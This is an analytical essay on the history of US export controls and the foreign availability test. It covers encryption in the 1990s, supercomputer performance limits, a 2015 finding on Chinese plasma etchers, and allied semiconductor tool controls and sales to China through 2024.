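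Under the ordinary test, a president could already override a finding of foreign availability for national security reasons, but for no more than eighteen months. Besides protecting secrets, Executive Order 13026 worked as an override with no deadline and no duty to publish reasons or negotiate with suppliers.

In the early 1990s officials defended the controls by denying that comparable foreign products existed. The surveys made that denial hard to maintain, and the government responded by changing the legal question so that the existence of such products did not matter. By 1996 the President's position no longer depended on the denial. This was probably the clearest effect of the surveys up to that point, though it was not the one their sponsors wanted.

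In a memorandum on the transfer dated the same day, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), Clinton also cited the growing use of encryption for legitimate privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. The interim rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December was part of a plan for "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain with legal authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the plan let companies export key recovery products of any strength, and 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop a recovery system within two years.

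### Attempts to restore the test

Members of Congress tried to put foreign availability back into the law. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1999 would have allowed the export of a wide range of encryption after a single 15-day technical review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department would have had to permit exports of other strong products with non-military uses if a foreign supplier sold comparable encryption "without effective restrictions".

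Senator John McCain's *Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade (PROTECT) Act* (1999) included the December 1997 count of 656 foreign products among its findings. It would have freed products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls. A stronger product could qualify for export in several ways, including if a foreign product "utilizing the same or greater key length or otherwise providing comparable security" was widely available outside the United States, or would be within twelve months.

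Suppose an American company wanted to export an email program with a 128-bit key, and a German company already sold a 128-bit program. The American company would apply to a new Encryption Export Advisory Board of twelve members, eight of them from the private sector, which would vote within 30 days. The Secretary would then have 30 days to accept or reject the board's finding. If he rejected it, he would have to explain in detail why the control would still work and how many sales would be lost because of it, and the company could challenge him in court. The President could still block particular products for particular countries or people, with no right of appeal.

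This rule was much easier to satisfy than the ordinary foreign availability test. It did not require the German program to have reached the country that worried Washington, or to be available there in any particular quantity. An equal key length was enough, even if the German programmers had done their work badly. The rule would have written into law the surveys' weakest inference, that a product's quality could be judged from the name and key length of its cipher. James Robinson, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, objected at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing that a foreign product could free an American one from export controls even if it served a different purpose, was hard to use or cost too much. The twelve-month forecast was also a problem, because a company could cite a competitor's product that did not exist yet.

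The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) accepted the surveys with little reservation. In its August 1999 report on the PROTECT Act, it wrote that the logic of the controls "breaks down" when foreign products are widely available, and it cited the new total of 805 foreign products. It also claimed that the survey had found a significant increase in the "production volume" of Germany, Britain, Japan and Mexico. The survey had no figures for volume, and Mexico's increase came from a single company.

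Senator John Kerry is the best example of a legislator persuaded by foreign availability. He told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 1999 that he had been cautious for years because he hoped American controls could shape demand abroad, but that the continued growth of foreign products had changed his mind. He then read out the survey's figures from that morning's *New York Times*. Kerry had signed on to McCain's bill in April, so the new total of 805 could help him explain his decision but cannot have prompted it. Earlier counts may have helped change his mind.

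Neither bill reached a vote in the full House or Senate. The SAFE Act had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the House, but the Armed Services and Intelligence committees reported much more restrictive versions, and the Rules Committee never chose which version should go forward. As in 1994, the evidence about foreign products persuaded most of the members who saw encryption as a trade issue, while the defence and intelligence committees resisted.

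### The case for controls despite foreign products

William Reinsch of the Commerce Department gave the most general defence of the controls. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that if foreign availability alone decided what to control, the United States would have no controls on machine tools, computers, chipmaking technology or the ingredients of chemical weapons, because it no longer had a monopoly on any of them. He thought it ironic that Congress had spent a year telling him that foreign availability was not decisive for satellites and computers, and now wanted it to be decisive for encryption. His point about consistency is fair, but it does not show that the encryption controls worked, and software is much harder to contain than a machine tool.

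He argued more specifically that the policy tried to influence the market standard, since most people, including some criminals, use whatever comes with their software. The National Research Council had good evidence of this habit from inside the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but limited its free download to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Any American could legally have the strong version, yet the weak one was much more widely used because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council's committee expected that many would not bother.

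If Americans would not go to a shop for stronger encryption, many foreigners probably would not look for an obscure foreign add-on. Weak defaults are therefore the best reason to think that the controls had some effect despite the 805 products. That reason is embarrassing for the policy, because millions of Americans also used the weak browser and the policy was not meant to expose them. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer.

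Barbara McNamara of the NSA defended the controls by pointing to the value of the communications her agency could still read. She reminded the senators that American codebreakers had learned of Japan's plan to invade Midway in the Second World War, and said that intelligence was worthless if it arrived too late. Even a breakable cipher can cause such delays if enough people use it. The NSA also learned from the licensing process which products were going abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Foreign products did not remove that benefit as long as American companies had most of the market. However, outsiders could not check how much intelligence the controls preserved, and McNamara offered the details only in a classified briefing.

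### The 1999 announcement and the 2000 rule

The administration had been relaxing its export controls in steps. In 1997 it allowed exports of strong encryption for financial transactions. In 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products to most destinations without requiring exporters to promise key recovery, and let insurers, medical users, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies have stronger products.

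The largest step came in September 1999, when, according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users after a technical review. Retail products could go to any recipient, including governments. Exports to seven countries that Washington classed as supporters of terrorism remained banned, and exporters would have to report many sales of products above 64 bits.

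Companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulations, and Commerce loosened them before issuing the final rule on 14 January 2000. The final rule placed lighter restrictions on source code, the form of a program that people write and read, than the draft had. It also expanded the definition of "retail" to include sales by mail order, telephone and electronic means. In October 2000 the government relaxed the rules again for exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

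Officials did not present any of this as the end of encryption controls. The *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce agency now called BIS, continued to list national security, foreign policy and law enforcement as the purpose of the controls. The foreign availability test still did not apply to encryption.

### Why the government gave way

The details of the settlement help somewhat to separate its causes. Officials kept a licence requirement for non-retail products sold to foreign governments, which were better able than most customers to buy elsewhere or build their own. They would have had little reason to keep it if they had concluded that foreign products made the controls futile. They also kept technical reviews and sales reports, after McNamara had complained in June that the PROTECT Act would cut the reviews short and abolish the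 reports. The administration seems to have given up the sales restrictions that cost industry most and kept the rules the NSA used to learn what was being sold.

The 2000 rule's special treatment of retail products looks more like Cantwell's old test than a test of foreign availability. Her definition of generally available software had covered shop sales, mail order, telephone orders and electronic distribution, and the rule's "retail" category covered nearly the same sales channels. A product qualified because of how its maker sold it, whether or not a foreign company sold something similar.

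Electronic commerce explains the earlier steps better than the surveys do. Banks, insurers, hospitals and online merchants got strong encryption first, although they had no better access to foreign products than other customers. They differed from other customers in having sensitive data and a respectable reason to protect it. Demand from such users was growing quickly. Reinsch told the Senate Commerce Committee that the number of internet hosts had risen from 5.8 million in January 1995 to 43.2 million in January 1999.

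The government also faced pressure from the courts. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish encryption source code, and held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion on 30 September to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. It probably explains why the January rule was generous towards source code, and in February Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his program online. It is a weaker explanation for the freedom given to ordinary commercial products, since most customers buy a program to run it and never see the code. Peter Junger, a law professor, won a similar ruling in April 2000, too late to influence the rule.

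The foreign availability argument did poorly in court. Philip Karn, who wanted to export a diskette of source code, argued that the same algorithms were already widely available in other countries. The judge treated this as a disagreement about foreign policy and, according to the Congressional Research Service, refused to "delve" into it.

Lobbying is hard to separate from the surveys, because industry groups paid for much of the counting and then used the results. They also had other arguments. Goodlatte quoted an estimate that the controls would cost American industry $60 billion and 200,000 jobs by 2000, which was far more alarming than a count of foreign programs. A majority of the House backed his bill, so the administration also had reason to fear a law that would take away its control over the decision. Its announcement came weeks after the last committee reports, which is consistent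 with an attempt to prevent such a law but does not prove it.

The failure of key recovery may have mattered most. From 1996 to 1998 the administration used export permission to reward companies that would build in a spare key. More than 60 companies submitted plans, and Reinsch said officials had learned from them that no single solution would suit everyone. Business, consumer and privacy groups disliked the idea from the start. Once the administration stopped asking for key recovery in return for 56-bit exports, the controls lost one of their main uses.

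Foreign products probably had their greatest influence on the plan for encryption programs to include a spare key for the police. A bank in Singapore had little reason to buy an American program with such a key if a German company sold one without it. The plan needed most suppliers to cooperate, and a list of several hundred foreign products was good evidence that they would not. But the plan also met strong opposition at home, and it might well have failed without any foreign competition.

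The surveys made it untenable to deny that foreign encryption existed, and they gave sympathetic legislators a number to put in their bills. They did not produce a statute or a finding of foreign availability, and the government kept its main controls for more than five years after Walker had listed 340 products. The counts contributed to the liberalisation, but probably only in a minor way. The foreign products themselves mattered more, because they made key recovery harder to sell and gave American companies a real complaint. The controls would probably have loosened at about the same time with a much shorter list, but this would have been less likely if American companies had faced no foreign competitors.

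## Government assessments of hardware: supercomputers and plasma etchers

In January 1996, ten months before President Clinton exempted encryption from the foreign availability test, his administration raised its limits on exports of powerful computers. It argued, much as encryption companies did, that buyers would get such products whatever the rules were. But a high-performance computer was a cabinet that could cost more than a million dollars, so officials could at least try to find out who made them, how many there were and where they had gone. In 2014, officials went to China to see whether a local company's etching machines matched American ones.

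### The limits on computing power

American officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure they calculated from the hardware alone. The rating was only a rough guide to how fast a machine would do any particular job. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, traced the history of the export limits.

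Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled nearly all computers bound for communist countries. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on machines such as the IBM PC-XT, because companies around the world were selling millions of personal computers and nobody could track them. Large computers remained controlled. Japan had begun to make good ones, so in 1984 Washington and Tokyo agreed to coordinate their exports, at first through a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS. Workstations soon exceeded it, including those made by Silicon Graphics, where an employee challenged Clinton to raise the limit when he visited in early 1993.

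The rules of January 1996 sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while the terrorist states in the fourth could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the limit depended on the customer. A civilian buyer could get a computer rated at up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but for a military buyer, or one working on weapons of mass destruction, the limit was 2,000. A 5,000-MTOPS machine could therefore go to a Chinese university without a licence, but not to a missile institute. Exporters had to determine which kind of buyer they were selling to, and some officials and companies told GAO that exporters lacked the information to do so, particularly in China.

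The table gives the main limits, taken from Goodman and colleagues, GAO and Fergusson.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, as defined by the United States and Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Third tier, military and weapons-related buyers |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Third tier, civilian buyers |
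| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier |

### Whether a computer can be controlled

Goodman and colleagues argued that a control on computers made sense only if three things were true: some important military problems needed a powerful computer, hostile countries had the skill to work on those problems, and it was possible to keep the computers away from those countries. They called the third condition controllability.

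Controllability differs from foreign availability, which requires a supplier outside American jurisdiction. A computer can be uncontrollable even if only American companies make it, because the companies and the government lose track of the machines once they are sold. Representative Cantwell's test for encryption software likewise did not depend on where a product came from.

The researchers judged how controllable a machine was from its size, age and price, how many existed, how the manufacturer sold it and how easily the owner could upgrade it. Their main example was the Silicon Graphics Challenge. Customers had installed several thousand of these, and the company sold many through dealers, so it did not always deal with the final user. A customer could buy a small version below the export limit for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and enlarge it later without an engineer from the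 company, by switching it off, adding processor boards and restarting it.

The researchers also assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after the first deliveries, when many units were in use and a second-hand market had developed. One manufacturer reported that customers removed half of its machines within four years of installing them, and the seller might not know where an old machine went next.

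On this basis, they estimated that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in mid-1995. They expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. That level was the lowest sensible limit for controls, since a lower one would burden American companies without keeping the machines from anyone. They then looked for military work that needed more computing power and found a group of research and design tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000.

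The administration's limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers fits this analysis fairly well, but only for a short time. The researchers forecast that machines of that power would be uncontrollable within two years, so they recommended a review at least every twelve months.

The researchers also looked for foreign machines that might make the American controls pointless, and found little. The machines that set the lower limit in 1995 were American. China's Galaxy-II had passed its official tests in 1992 at 400 million calculations a second. India's Param 8600 had 64 imported processors and a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion. China, India and Russia, the three countries in the survey, were all building computers around Western chips, and the researchers expected them to stay at least several months behind American practice and probably years behind on the most advanced systems.

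A country could also connect many ordinary workstations into a cluster. The study treated most clusters as uncontrollable, since anyone could buy the parts and download the software, but largely left them out of the calculation. The connections between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than those inside a large computer. Poor connections hardly matter when the work divides into independent pieces, as in many kinds of image analysis, but they do matter in weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results.

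Controllability is a sensible idea, but the study gave no clear way to measure it. The researchers defined a controllable machine as one that the government and companies could track at a tolerable cost, and conceded that people would disagree about what was tolerable. Companies put the number of installations that would be too many to track at anywhere from about 200 to several thousand. Even the main example, the Silicon Graphics Challenge, was unclear. The company was confident that it still knew where nearly all the machines were, but it could not know how many processors their owners had added.

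### GAO's review of the computer decision

GAO examined the 1996 decision in two reports published on 16 September 1998. By then Congress was worried because 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

The first report mainly examined the reasons for raising the limits. GAO found that the Stanford study had been key to the decision but contained no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The study called the cost of stopping leaks intolerable without estimating it. It also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, although the government had asked for this. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers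 when the study put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that. They could defend this limit as enforceable only by rejecting the study, which was the administration's main reason for raising the civilian limit to 7,000 MTOPS.

The change greatly reduced the number of computer licences Commerce approved, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

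For its companion report on foreign suppliers, GAO used market data and brochures, met manufacturers in France, Germany and Britain, and interviewed officials in six countries. It found three Japanese companies that competed with American ones worldwide. Two had sold nothing to the third tier, and the other, Fujitsu, reported some of its sales only by region. One German company had sold several computers above 2,000 MTOPS there. A British company said it could make computers that fast but had never sold one outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain also had their own export controls. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

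GAO also reported that American companies could not name a single sale lost to a foreign competitor in the third tier. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because since January 1996 they had been free to sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to most civilian customers there, so a Chinese university had little reason to look for a German supplier. A Commerce study from June 1995 is more useful because the old limits still applied then. It also found that American companies controlled the world market and that European ones were uncompetitive outside Europe.

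Some claims about foreign machines were hard to check. China had announced a new Galaxy computer of 13,000 MTOPS, but American officials could confirm only earlier models of about 2,500 MTOPS. India had refused to let American officials test its Param computers. Commerce told GAO that some foreign manufacturers competed with American ones, but GAO's staff had visited Singapore and found it could not yet make such machines.

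In its reply to GAO, Commerce dismissed foreign availability as a "Cold War concept" that was too narrow for a global market. It preferred "worldwide" availability, which would include the many American computers already in use abroad. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls had to be set above the level of foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States helped create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

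GAO had much better evidence than Commerce about foreign suppliers, but this did not refute Commerce's argument about leaks, which concerned resold American machines. When GAO asked for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, the agencies could not provide any. This is only mildly reassuring, because China did not agree to American checks on such machines until June 1998, and the checks usually confirmed a computer's location but not how it was being used.

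The licensing rules were also part of the problem. An exporter could sell a small machine without a licence because officials rated its performance as it left the factory. GAO recommended that the government study rating each model at the highest performance its owner could reach by adding processors. Under that approach, the small machine would have needed a licence too.

In their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the Stanford researchers concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because few applications strongly met all three of their conditions. As the limits kept rising, GAO continued to object to the explanations for the increases. In its review of two increases in 2000, GAO complained that the President's reports to Congress considered only individual computers and ignored the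 clusters that other countries could build. This criticism was fair, but it weakened the case for control, since clusters were another way to get computing power without an American supercomputer. By January 2002, as Fergusson records, the limit for the third tier was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of six years earlier.

The administration never had to apply the foreign availability test to the computers. The test can oblige the government to remove a control, but a president can also remove one without a finding. The 1995 study correctly predicted that freely obtainable computing power would rise quickly, though the government had acted on thin evidence.

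### The Chinese etching machines

BIS did use the formal test for anisotropic plasma etchers. These cut mainly downwards, so they can make narrow, steep-sided trenches without removing too much material under the pattern.

On 16 July 2014 the trade association Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI) told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that China could already get such etchers from Chinese companies. BIS decided that the claim had enough evidence to justify an assessment, which it opened on 8 September. Its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) gave the public 15 days to comment.

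The control applied to etchers designed to make features of 65 nanometres or less with a variation across the wafer of no more than 10 per cent. BIS measured the variation as three standard deviations and ignored at most the outer 2 millimetres of the wafer. For example, if the measurements on a wafer average 200 units with a standard deviation of 6, three standard deviations are 18, or 9 per cent of the average, so the etcher meets this part of the definition. With a standard deviation of 8, the variation would be 12 per cent, and American companies could export the etcher to China without a licence under this entry.

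The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for the names of Chinese plasma etcher models and their makers, test results, and figures for Chinese production, sales and exports. It noted that chipmakers used plasma etchers to make components for radars, satellites and mobile phone networks, so the equipment had military significance.

BIS staff then went to China, where they visited a company that made etchers meeting the technical limits and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to order) that was using a Chinese etcher. BIS also consulted other agencies and American exporters. In February 2015 the under secretary in charge of BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the etchers met all four criteria. The decision came about five months after BIS opened the case, much faster than the average in the 1980s.

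### What one toolmaker and one foundry can show

The visits gave BIS much better evidence of quality than the encryption surveys, because they showed a product in use. A foundry that uses an etcher soon learns whether it works, because a bad etch ruins wafers that have already been through many steps. The foundry is also an independent user with money at stake, although it might have bought a Chinese machine partly to please the government, or used it only for the easier steps.

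Inspection also has weaknesses as evidence. It requires the host's permission, and India had refused to let the Americans test its computers. A company will also naturally show visitors its best machine. Outsiders could check Hoffman's list, but they have to trust BIS about what its staff saw. The Federal Register notice did not name the toolmaker or the foundry, and it gave no performance figures for the Chinese etcher.

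Those figures matter because the control had no lower limit on feature size. It covered etchers that could just reach 65 nanometres as well as ones that could make features a third of that size. If the Chinese machine was comparable only to the least capable etchers in the entry, removing the whole entry would also lift controls on the best American ones. BIS may have compared the machines over the full range, but the notice doesn't include enough information to check.

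The visits are weakest as evidence of sufficient quantity. BIS's public explanation does not include the number of etchers the company made, the number the foundry had or the number the Chinese armed forces needed. BIS may have known much more than it published, because it had asked for production and sales figures, which companies could submit in confidence.

How much this matters depends on what counts as military need. Suppose the armed forces want 50,000 chips a year and a foundry gets 500 working chips from each wafer, so it has to process 100 wafers. If each wafer needs 30 rounds of etching, an etcher that handles 20 wafers an hour would finish all 3,000 rounds in 150 hours, less than a week. The foundry would need several machines because different layers need different kinds of etcher, but a visitor could see that one factory had enough.

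Now suppose that officials count the whole civilian chip industry as part of the country's military potential, and that it processes 12 million wafers a year. With the same etching time per wafer, the industry needs 18 million machine-hours a year, or 2,250 etchers running for 8,000 hours each. A visit to one foundry would be almost no evidence that the country had that many. A visit to the toolmaker would help more, because the staff could look at its assembly space, order book and suppliers. But a company that could build 50 etchers a year would need 45 years to supply them all.

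The smaller calculation is closer to the regulation's wording. On that reading, one productive toolmaker and one working foundry could reasonably be enough to show foreign availability, but not to show that American companies had nothing left to sell in China or that refusing to sell would not slow the growth of its chip industry.

A count of products would have been worse evidence here. Ten Chinese models in a catalogue could all be prototypes, while one model in regular production might meet the whole military need. The encryption lists at least showed that supply did not depend on one company. A single etcher company can become unable to supply etchers if it loses access to an important foreign part. The Bureau of Industry and Security now asks claimants for production quantities, estimated demand, and the extent to which a foreign item is based on American technology.

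### The etch control after 2015

The etchers remained controlled for a time after the positive finding. The American control implemented an entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list, so BIS sent the State Department a proposal to remove the entry. The United States later removed the 65-nanometre control from its own list.

In October 2022, BIS introduced a new category of controlled tools for making advanced chips. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved those tools into the main entries for chipmaking equipment and added further types, including some etchers for newer chip designs. The new controls were for national security and covered China. They are consistent with the 2015 finding, because a company that can make a good 65-nanometre etcher may be unable to make one for a much more difficult process.

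In 2015 BIS asked the Wassenaar members to remove a control, but in 2023 it imposed controls first and said it expected the members to adopt them later. Several companies and other commenters had warned that foreign tools outside American control could undercut the rules. One objected that a restriction on equipment for depositing tungsten covered tools that were available outside the United States and that chipmakers used for older chips. BIS said in general terms that its revisions addressed such concerns, and it invited comments on any changes in foreign availability since October 2022. This request was informal, without the deadlines or the formal finding that SEMI had obtained.

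### The record of formal assessments

Formal findings of foreign availability have been rare. In GAO's 1988 count, Commerce had finished nine assessments, and only two, on wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector, had led to decontrol because of foreign availability. Another 26 were still open in July 1987, the oldest after almost four years.

The results then improved for exporters. Between September 1987 and January 1988, Commerce removed controls on some ship propellers and a herbicide, and published positive findings on jig grinders and wire bonders. Industry had also become more interested, filing seven of its ten claims after the wafer saws were decontrolled in March 1987.

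The later record is much thinner. Fergusson reported in 2003 that the Office of Foreign Availability, which Congress had created to do this work, no longer existed. He quoted the export control specialist William Root, who attributed this largely to the fact that substantial activity in the 1980s and early 1990s had produced "only meager results". The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses the 2014–15 etching case in its guidance for exporters as its example of a decontrol assessment for a controlled country.

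The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2016), a paperwork estimate, refers to the small number of claims received and allows for two a year, a forecast that may have been higher than the real number. It estimates that a claim takes 105 hours to prepare, or $3,675 at an assumed rate of $35 an hour. This is a trivial sum for a company that sells etching machines, so the cost of the paperwork probably does not explain why so few companies applied. In 1987, companies had said they doubted that a claim would achieve anything and worried that it would expose trade secrets, and these are more plausible reasons.

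The number of formal findings understates how often foreign supply influenced the controls. By July 1987 Commerce had also begun 38 less formal reviews of foreign products to help with its annual revision of the control list. GAO notes that CoCom decontrolled 16-bit microcomputers that October as part of a wider review of computers, before Commerce had published a finding on them. Officials also raised the supercomputer limits outside the formal test. In all these decisions, they could use evidence about substitutes without proving that an item met the four criteria.

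## Sales records: chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan

SEMI's 2014 claim was about etchers made by a Chinese company. But a Chinese chipmaker could also have bought etchers from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that competes directly with American toolmakers. The foreign availability test treats companies in allied countries like any other foreign source. Nearly all lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. An American control on such tools may therefore achieve little unless the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict them too.

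### Which steps have several suppliers

Besides lithography and etching, chip factories repeatedly carry out deposition, which adds a thin film to the wafer, and inspection, which finds defects. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of world sales in 2024 from revenue that companies reported to a market research firm. For inspection and measurement, the Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, put the American company KLA's share at about 60 per cent. A dash in the table means neither source gives a share.

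| Step | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | – | 17% | 79% | 4% at most |
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | – | 11% |
| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Inspection and measurement | about 60% (KLA alone) | – | – | – |

On these figures, a control that binds only American companies looks weakest in etching, where Japan already has more than a quarter of the market. It looks stronger in inspection, where the two largest suppliers are American. KLA's share there is more than four times that of Applied Materials, its nearest competitor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026). American companies have almost no lithography tools to withhold.

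The broad categories include some much narrower markets. Using data from about 2021, Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* shows that Nikon made 9 per cent of the most common type of immersion machine and ASML made the rest. Two Japanese companies made 96 per cent of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before printing. Etching was two markets, with American companies making 84 per cent of sales of tools for etching conductors and Tokyo Electron making 60 per cent of sales of tools for etching insulators.

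Market share is a rough guide to whether one supplier could replace another. Tokyo Electron may not make an equivalent to a particular American etcher, or may lack the factory capacity to build more. Nikon's 9 per cent share, by contrast, could understate its importance, since a buyer that ASML turned away would need only enough machines for its own factory. CSET warned against using the shares to judge what a company can make.

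The foreign availability test also considers one item at a time, but a chip factory needs tools for every step of production. ASML told congressional investigators that its best immersion machines could print their smallest features only in combination with advanced deposition and etching equipment. So a plentiful supply of lithography machines would not be enough if the factory could not get the other tools.

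### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the controls

In July 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced contract manufacturer of processors. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports this, citing Reuters. ASML reported no EUV sales to China from 2022 to 2024. Because no other company sells EUV machines, a single government's refusal was enough to end China's access to new ones.

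The American controls of October 2022 covered many more kinds of tool. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes their targets as American-made equipment with no foreign alternative, so officials seem to have considered substitutes informally when drawing up the list. But Dutch and Japanese companies might have developed alternatives eventually. In January 2023 the three governments reached a deal that some officials preferred to call an "understanding", according to 6do.world's copy of *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, another CSIS paper. Both allies had new controls by the end of that year. This was slightly faster than the eighteen months a president gets to negotiate under the ordinary foreign availability test.

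The allies' controls were narrower than the American ones. Japan required licences for 23 types of technology, and the Netherlands restricted a small number of products, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. Neither country named China as a country of concern. Japan also had no equivalent of the American Entity List, which names foreign companies that generally need a licence to receive American goods.

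In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. It updated its licence requirements again in September 2024. But Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, told a House subcommittee that Dutch rules still allowed certain Chinese companies to buy the older NXT:1980i for making less advanced chips.

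The United States can also restrict foreign products directly. Under its foreign direct product rules, it claims authority over certain goods made abroad because they were made with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added chipmaking equipment to these rules. The additions cover certain foreign tools made with American technology, and tools containing chips that could not have been made without it.

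Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds a deposition tool without American help, but the tool contains a small control chip made in a factory that used American etchers. If the tool is of a listed type and the rules cover the Chinese buyer, the company needs a licence from Washington. An American exporter would also find it hard to cite the tool as evidence of foreign availability, because the test requires a source outside US jurisdiction.

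The rules exempt 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have country-wide controls of their own. Without the exemption, the United States could in principle claim authority over most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron make, because almost every complex machine contains a chip. Their sales to China therefore continue partly because Washington has chosen to rely on diplomacy. But *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes a bill, the MATCH Act, that would force ASML to follow the same restrictions as its American competitors.

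### What five toolmakers sold to China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained the kind of sales records that GAO had thought foreign manufacturers were unlikely to share. ASML and Tokyo Electron provided theirs, as did three American companies, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Together the five had an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools. The committee published its findings in October 2025.

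The table shows their sales to China in fiscal years 2022 and 2024. The figures for state-owned buyers come from a 2025 press release by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry*. Approximate figures are calculated from percentages that the committee published.

| Sales to China | 2022 | 2024 |
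|---|---|---|
| All five companies | about $23 billion | $38 billion |
| To state-owned buyers | $9.5 billion | $26.2 billion |
| To other buyers | about $13 billion | about $12 billion |
| By the three American companies to buyers already restricted | about $1.8 billion | $0.79 billion |
| By ASML and Tokyo Electron to buyers already restricted | less than $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

All of the growth came from state-owned buyers. By 2024 China provided 39 per cent of the five companies' worldwide revenue, ranging from 36 per cent at ASML and Applied Materials to 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron. The committee argued that China would have bought the equipment elsewhere or built it at home if it could. The inference is reasonable for Chinese tools, because the Chinese government had wanted chipmakers to buy them for years. CSIS estimated that Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 per cent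 of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, and the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent.

If the question is whether American controls work alone, the same records are evidence for foreign availability. The committee called a buyer restricted if it or an affiliated company was on any of three lists: the Entity List, a list of companies in which Americans may not invest, or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to already restricted buyers fell by about $1 billion, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's rose by more than $2.8 billion. The committee did not claim that any of these sales broke the law.

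Foreign companies' total sales to these buyers overstate the business that American companies lost to them. ASML made $2.98 billion of the $4.21 billion in 2024 sales, and most of its machines cannot have replaced American ones because no American company competes with it in lithography. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better upper limit on the loss, though Tokyo Electron would have made some of those sales anyway.

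The American figures also have problems. Applied Materials counted sales to companies that were restricted in November 2024, even if those companies were unrestricted when they bought, and it left out their affiliates, so the American total could be too high or too low. A footnote in the committee's report also gives a 16 per cent rise in American sales where the main text gives a fall of 56 per cent. The discrepancy probably comes from confusing, in the footnote, sales to buyers that were already restricted with sales to buyers restricted later.

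Much of the American trade moved to new customers in China. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Several of these, including the chipmakers SwaySure and Pengxinxu, were added to the Entity List only in December 2024. In such cases, the same network of Chinese companies could still buy American tools through a different buyer. Counting companies that were restricted later as well as those already restricted, Lam and KLA together earned 20 per cent of their 2024 revenue from restricted companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron earned 19 per cent.

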